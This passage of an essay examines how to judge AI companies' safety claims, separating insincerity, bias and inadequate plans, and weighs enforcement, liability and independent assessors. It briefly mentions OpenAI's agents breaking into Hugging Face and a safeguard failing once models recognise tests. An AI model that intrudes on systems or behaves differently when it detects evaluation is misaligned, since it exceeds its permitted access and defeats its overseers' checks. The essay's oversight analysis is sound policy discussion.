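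His opponents can answer that a thermostat keeps a room warm without wanting to, and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whatever was going on inside them. Both sides can then ask whether a model keeps working towards the same result when people put obstacles in its way. Researchers can test that without deciding whether the model has an inner life or knowing anything about Anthropic's share sale.

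### A confident answer to an easier question

The participant who said the companies were only pretending was fairly sure that Sam Altman is a liar who doesn't care about alignment, and so gave no weight to his signature on a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But they were much less sure whether ordinary machine-learning research could solve alignment, and admitted to knowing more about how companies behave than about technical safety.

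The debate depended heavily on that technical question, so they tried to answer it using what they knew about people. The commenter thought that most people who believe ordinary research will work probably did so out of convenience, because the belief lets them take an enjoyable, prestigious, well-paid job without feeling guilty. The opponent had heard the same argument about theoretical alignment research, that it lets people escape a very competitive field for a pleasant job at a non-profit, and found neither version convincing.

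Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described this kind of substitution in 2002, arguing that people who face a hard question often answer a related, easier one without noticing. In a study they discuss, students' reported happiness barely correlated with how many dates they had been on recently, unless the researchers asked about the dates first. Most people find it easier to judge whether an executive seems trustworthy than whether a training method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet, and after a week of news about the executive, the easier question is also the one on their minds.

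The commenter's suspicion was still relevant. Like the discovery that an assessor is biased, it takes away support for the claim that the research will work, but it gives no reason to think the research will fail. The commenter could have concluded, "I can't judge this research, and many of the people who can judge it have a stake in it, so I want to hear from some who don't."

### Old fears, shared danger and past sacrifices

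Defenders of the companies often argue that the leaders deserve trust because they have worried about AI for years. As Scott Alexander's essay showed, the early warnings are good evidence that the leaders didn't invent the danger to sell products. They are very little evidence that the leaders know how to prevent it. An architect can fear earthquakes for decades and still design a building that can't withstand one. Big Technology accepts that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear AI, but warns readers not to mistake their confidence for knowledge.

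Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, recalls that when a Bloomberg reporter asked Altman three years earlier why people should trust him with so much power, Altman replied, "You shouldn't." Defenders would have a stronger case if they said that the charge of hype is a waste of time, given the leaders' long record of worry, and then discussed whether the plans are any good.

Another common defence is that the leaders would die too. In a second online debate, a defender of the companies pointed out that Altman and Amodei have families, and that no amount of money would save them from a misaligned superintelligence. He compared them to a king who takes the same experimental vaccine as his subjects. Taking the vaccine is good evidence that the king believes in it, but he could still be wrong about whether it works. The defender's opponent replied that people tend to face more pressure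 to rationalise a decision when the stakes are higher.

The comparison also assumes that the king and his subjects stand to gain the same amount. Suppose that everyone values their present life at 100, and that AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody. If it doesn't, an ordinary person's life will be worth 105 and a company founder's will be worth 150. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 105, or 94.5, to the ordinary person, who should refuse it. It is worth 135 to the founder, who should accept it even though he would die in the same disaster. So a founder's willingness to risk his own life doesn't show that the risk is acceptable to everyone else. Defenders can fairly claim that it suggests he doesn't think his plan is hopeless.

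Companies also list the sacrifices they have made for safety, as Amodei did in his reply to Nathan Calvin. A sacrifice can show that someone cares, but its size is weak evidence of what it achieved, since a company can spend a billion dollars on a safeguard that doesn't work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks people's opinion of Anthropic should depend largely on how hard they believe the problem is. If Anthropic's methods can solve it, the company looks great, and if it is much too hard for them, "things look rather grim for everyone". Amodei's list would defend the plan better if he stated which danger each sacrifice reduced and by roughly how much.

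### Objections heard as insults

A company's defenders sometimes hear a criticism of its plan as an attack on their character. Fortune (2025) describes an emotional podcast interview in which Amodei denied that he wanted to control the AI industry and expressed deep anger at being called a "doomer". Both complaints were about him, so it was reasonable to reply by talking about himself. The same reply would not address the objection of Gavin Baker, a technology investor. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) quotes him as not wanting "a few humans in control of intelligence". Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, but he thinks the rules Amodei wants would give too few people too much power.

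Something similar happened in November 2026, when Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject, including one in February that people would want to hand decisions to AI when lives or safety were at stake. A critic can grant that Amodei values free will and still ask which decisions he would hand over, and how people could take them back if the AI turned out to be unreliable. Amodei also complained that some other chief executives call AI just a tool without making their products any different. If he is right, they are inconsistent, but that doesn't answer the critic's questions.

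This habit can do harm inside a company too. If an engineer says that a safeguard will fail once models can recognise tests, and her manager thinks she is calling him careless, she may not mention the next problem. Managers can guard against this by imagining that the objection came from someone who admires them. Critics can help by pointing out technical faults without calling people liars.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) criticises Anthropic in a way that is easier to reply to. CA23 infers from the company's conduct that it means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It would then complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed, but begins by defending it, arguing,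 for example, that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy and that it has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

CA23 then separates objections to the strategy itself from more general ones. One objection is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use. Anthropic could reply with its own estimate of the lead, or explain why a month would be enough, without anyone having to defend their integrity.

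### Two companies with the same chance of success

Mixing up the questions can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 20% if a company does nothing. Company A has a plan that works 60% of the time, but follows it only half the time. Company B always follows its plan, which works 40% of the time. A's chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%, and B's is also 40%.

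A government then forces both companies to follow their plans. A's chance rises to 60%, while B's stays at 40%, because B was already doing everything it had promised. If the government instead paid for research that made each plan work 20 percentage points more often, B's chance would rise to 60%, but A's would rise to only 50%, because A would still ignore its plan half the time.

| Company | Now | With enforcement | With better methods | With both |
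|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

If campaigners spent a year persuading lawmakers that B's leaders are liars, lawmakers might send inspectors, who would report every month that B is following its plan perfectly. The plan would still fail 60% of the time, but B could now cite the government's reports in answer to its critics.

Bias would require yet another remedy. Suppose B could switch to a slower plan that works 60% of the time, but its leaders honestly believe their present plan works just as well. B would need someone outside the company to compare the two plans, and a reason to act on the result. Inspectors wouldn't help, and since the better plan already exists, B wouldn't need more research.

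### Matching the remedy to the fault

Enforcement is a good remedy when a company never meant to keep its promises. Courts and inspectors can make it expensive to break a promise, so the executives' sincerity matters less. Enforcement also helps when a well-meaning company has too few testers, since the threat of a fine gives it a reason to hire more.

Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, is less reliable against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safeguard would cost $30 billion and lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It would save society $100 billion on average, so the company should install it. But if the company is worth $2 trillion, the safeguard would save its owners only about $20 billion on average, which is less than it costs. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.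 Penalties for skipping a safeguard therefore have to apply before any harm occurs.

Liability does even less to correct bias. An executive who sincerely believes that his model is harmless expects never to pay, so the threat hardly affects him. He needs an independent assessor, but it may be hard to find one whom everybody accepts. Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and accept free use of the companies' models. Sceptics in the industry object in particular to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic. These ties haven't stopped METR from publicly criticising Anthropic's evidence, but a rival company could still reasonably ask for a different assessor.

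It would help if companies didn't choose or pay their own assessors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Normally each factory hired the auditor who measured its pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, and some of the false reporting was dishonest, so the experiment can't show how much the same reforms would reduce sincere bias.

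If the plan is inadequate, the company needs better methods or more time to find them. Extra time helps little unless somebody spends it looking for those methods. If researchers looking for a missing method have a 10% chance of finding it each year, a two-year delay gives them a 19% chance.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows that a law can combine several of these remedies. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino said that an independent evaluator's assessment was meant to support the government when it asks a court to block a model, and that the draft preserved the role of state courts' liability law. The draft did not include Amodei's ideas for slowing the whole industry, partly because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. On Cimino's account, the draft dealt more fully with broken promises and biased judgement than with plans that fail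 because the industry is moving too fast. Mowshowitz doubts that it was strong enough even for what it set out to do.

### The case against separating the questions

Some critics think that carefully separating the questions mostly helps the companies. Many people who study AI safety know and like researchers at the companies. If critics must always begin by granting that these researchers are sincere, the companies share in the researchers' good reputation. Critics then politely question people who can't change the company's decisions and put too little pressure on those who can. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him within days, without first establishing whether he meant well.

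Judging each criticism separately can also lead a regulator to clear a company wrongly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is insincere, a 40% chance that it is badly biased and a 40% chance that its plan is inadequate. If the regulator upholds only criticisms that are more likely than not to be true, it will reject all three. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one is true is about 78%.

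A third reason for distrust is that the company controls much of the evidence. It decides which tests to run and who may see the results, so outsiders who wait for proof of a particular fault may never get it. The Mint column says that Anthropic recently refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but when one side could easily have produced evidence and didn't, courts sometimes infer that the evidence was unfavorable. Approving a dangerous model would also do much more harm than delaying a safe one. If it would do 99 times as much harm, a regulator should approve a model only when she is more than 99% sure it is safe.

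A regulator deciding whether to allow a model should add up all the ways it could go wrong, and she can refuse permission without knowing which of them is real. People who want to ban superintelligence have even less need to know, because a ban would prevent the harm in every case. But if the regulator refuses, the company will ask what it has to change. She needs some idea of what is wrong before she can tell it whether to hire inspectors, bring in an outside assessor or find a better method.

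The first objection describes a real habit, but the habit comes from mixing the questions. Someone who keeps them apart won't treat a researcher's honesty as evidence that her employer will keep its promises or that its methods work. The scientists who condemned He Jiankui objected to what he had done, and they didn't need to explain his motives to do so.

It is sensible to start out distrusting a company that holds the evidence, but that distrust should depend on what the company does next. Anthropic disclosed in August that its biology filters had not covered some contractors' chats. If critics treat companies that admit such failures the same as those that hide them, hiding a failure will do a company less harm than admitting it, and other companies will learn to hide theirs. A critic who distrusts Anthropic can avoid this by saying in advance what would make her trust it more. For example,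 she might promise to give its test results more weight once outside evaluators can publish their findings without its approval.
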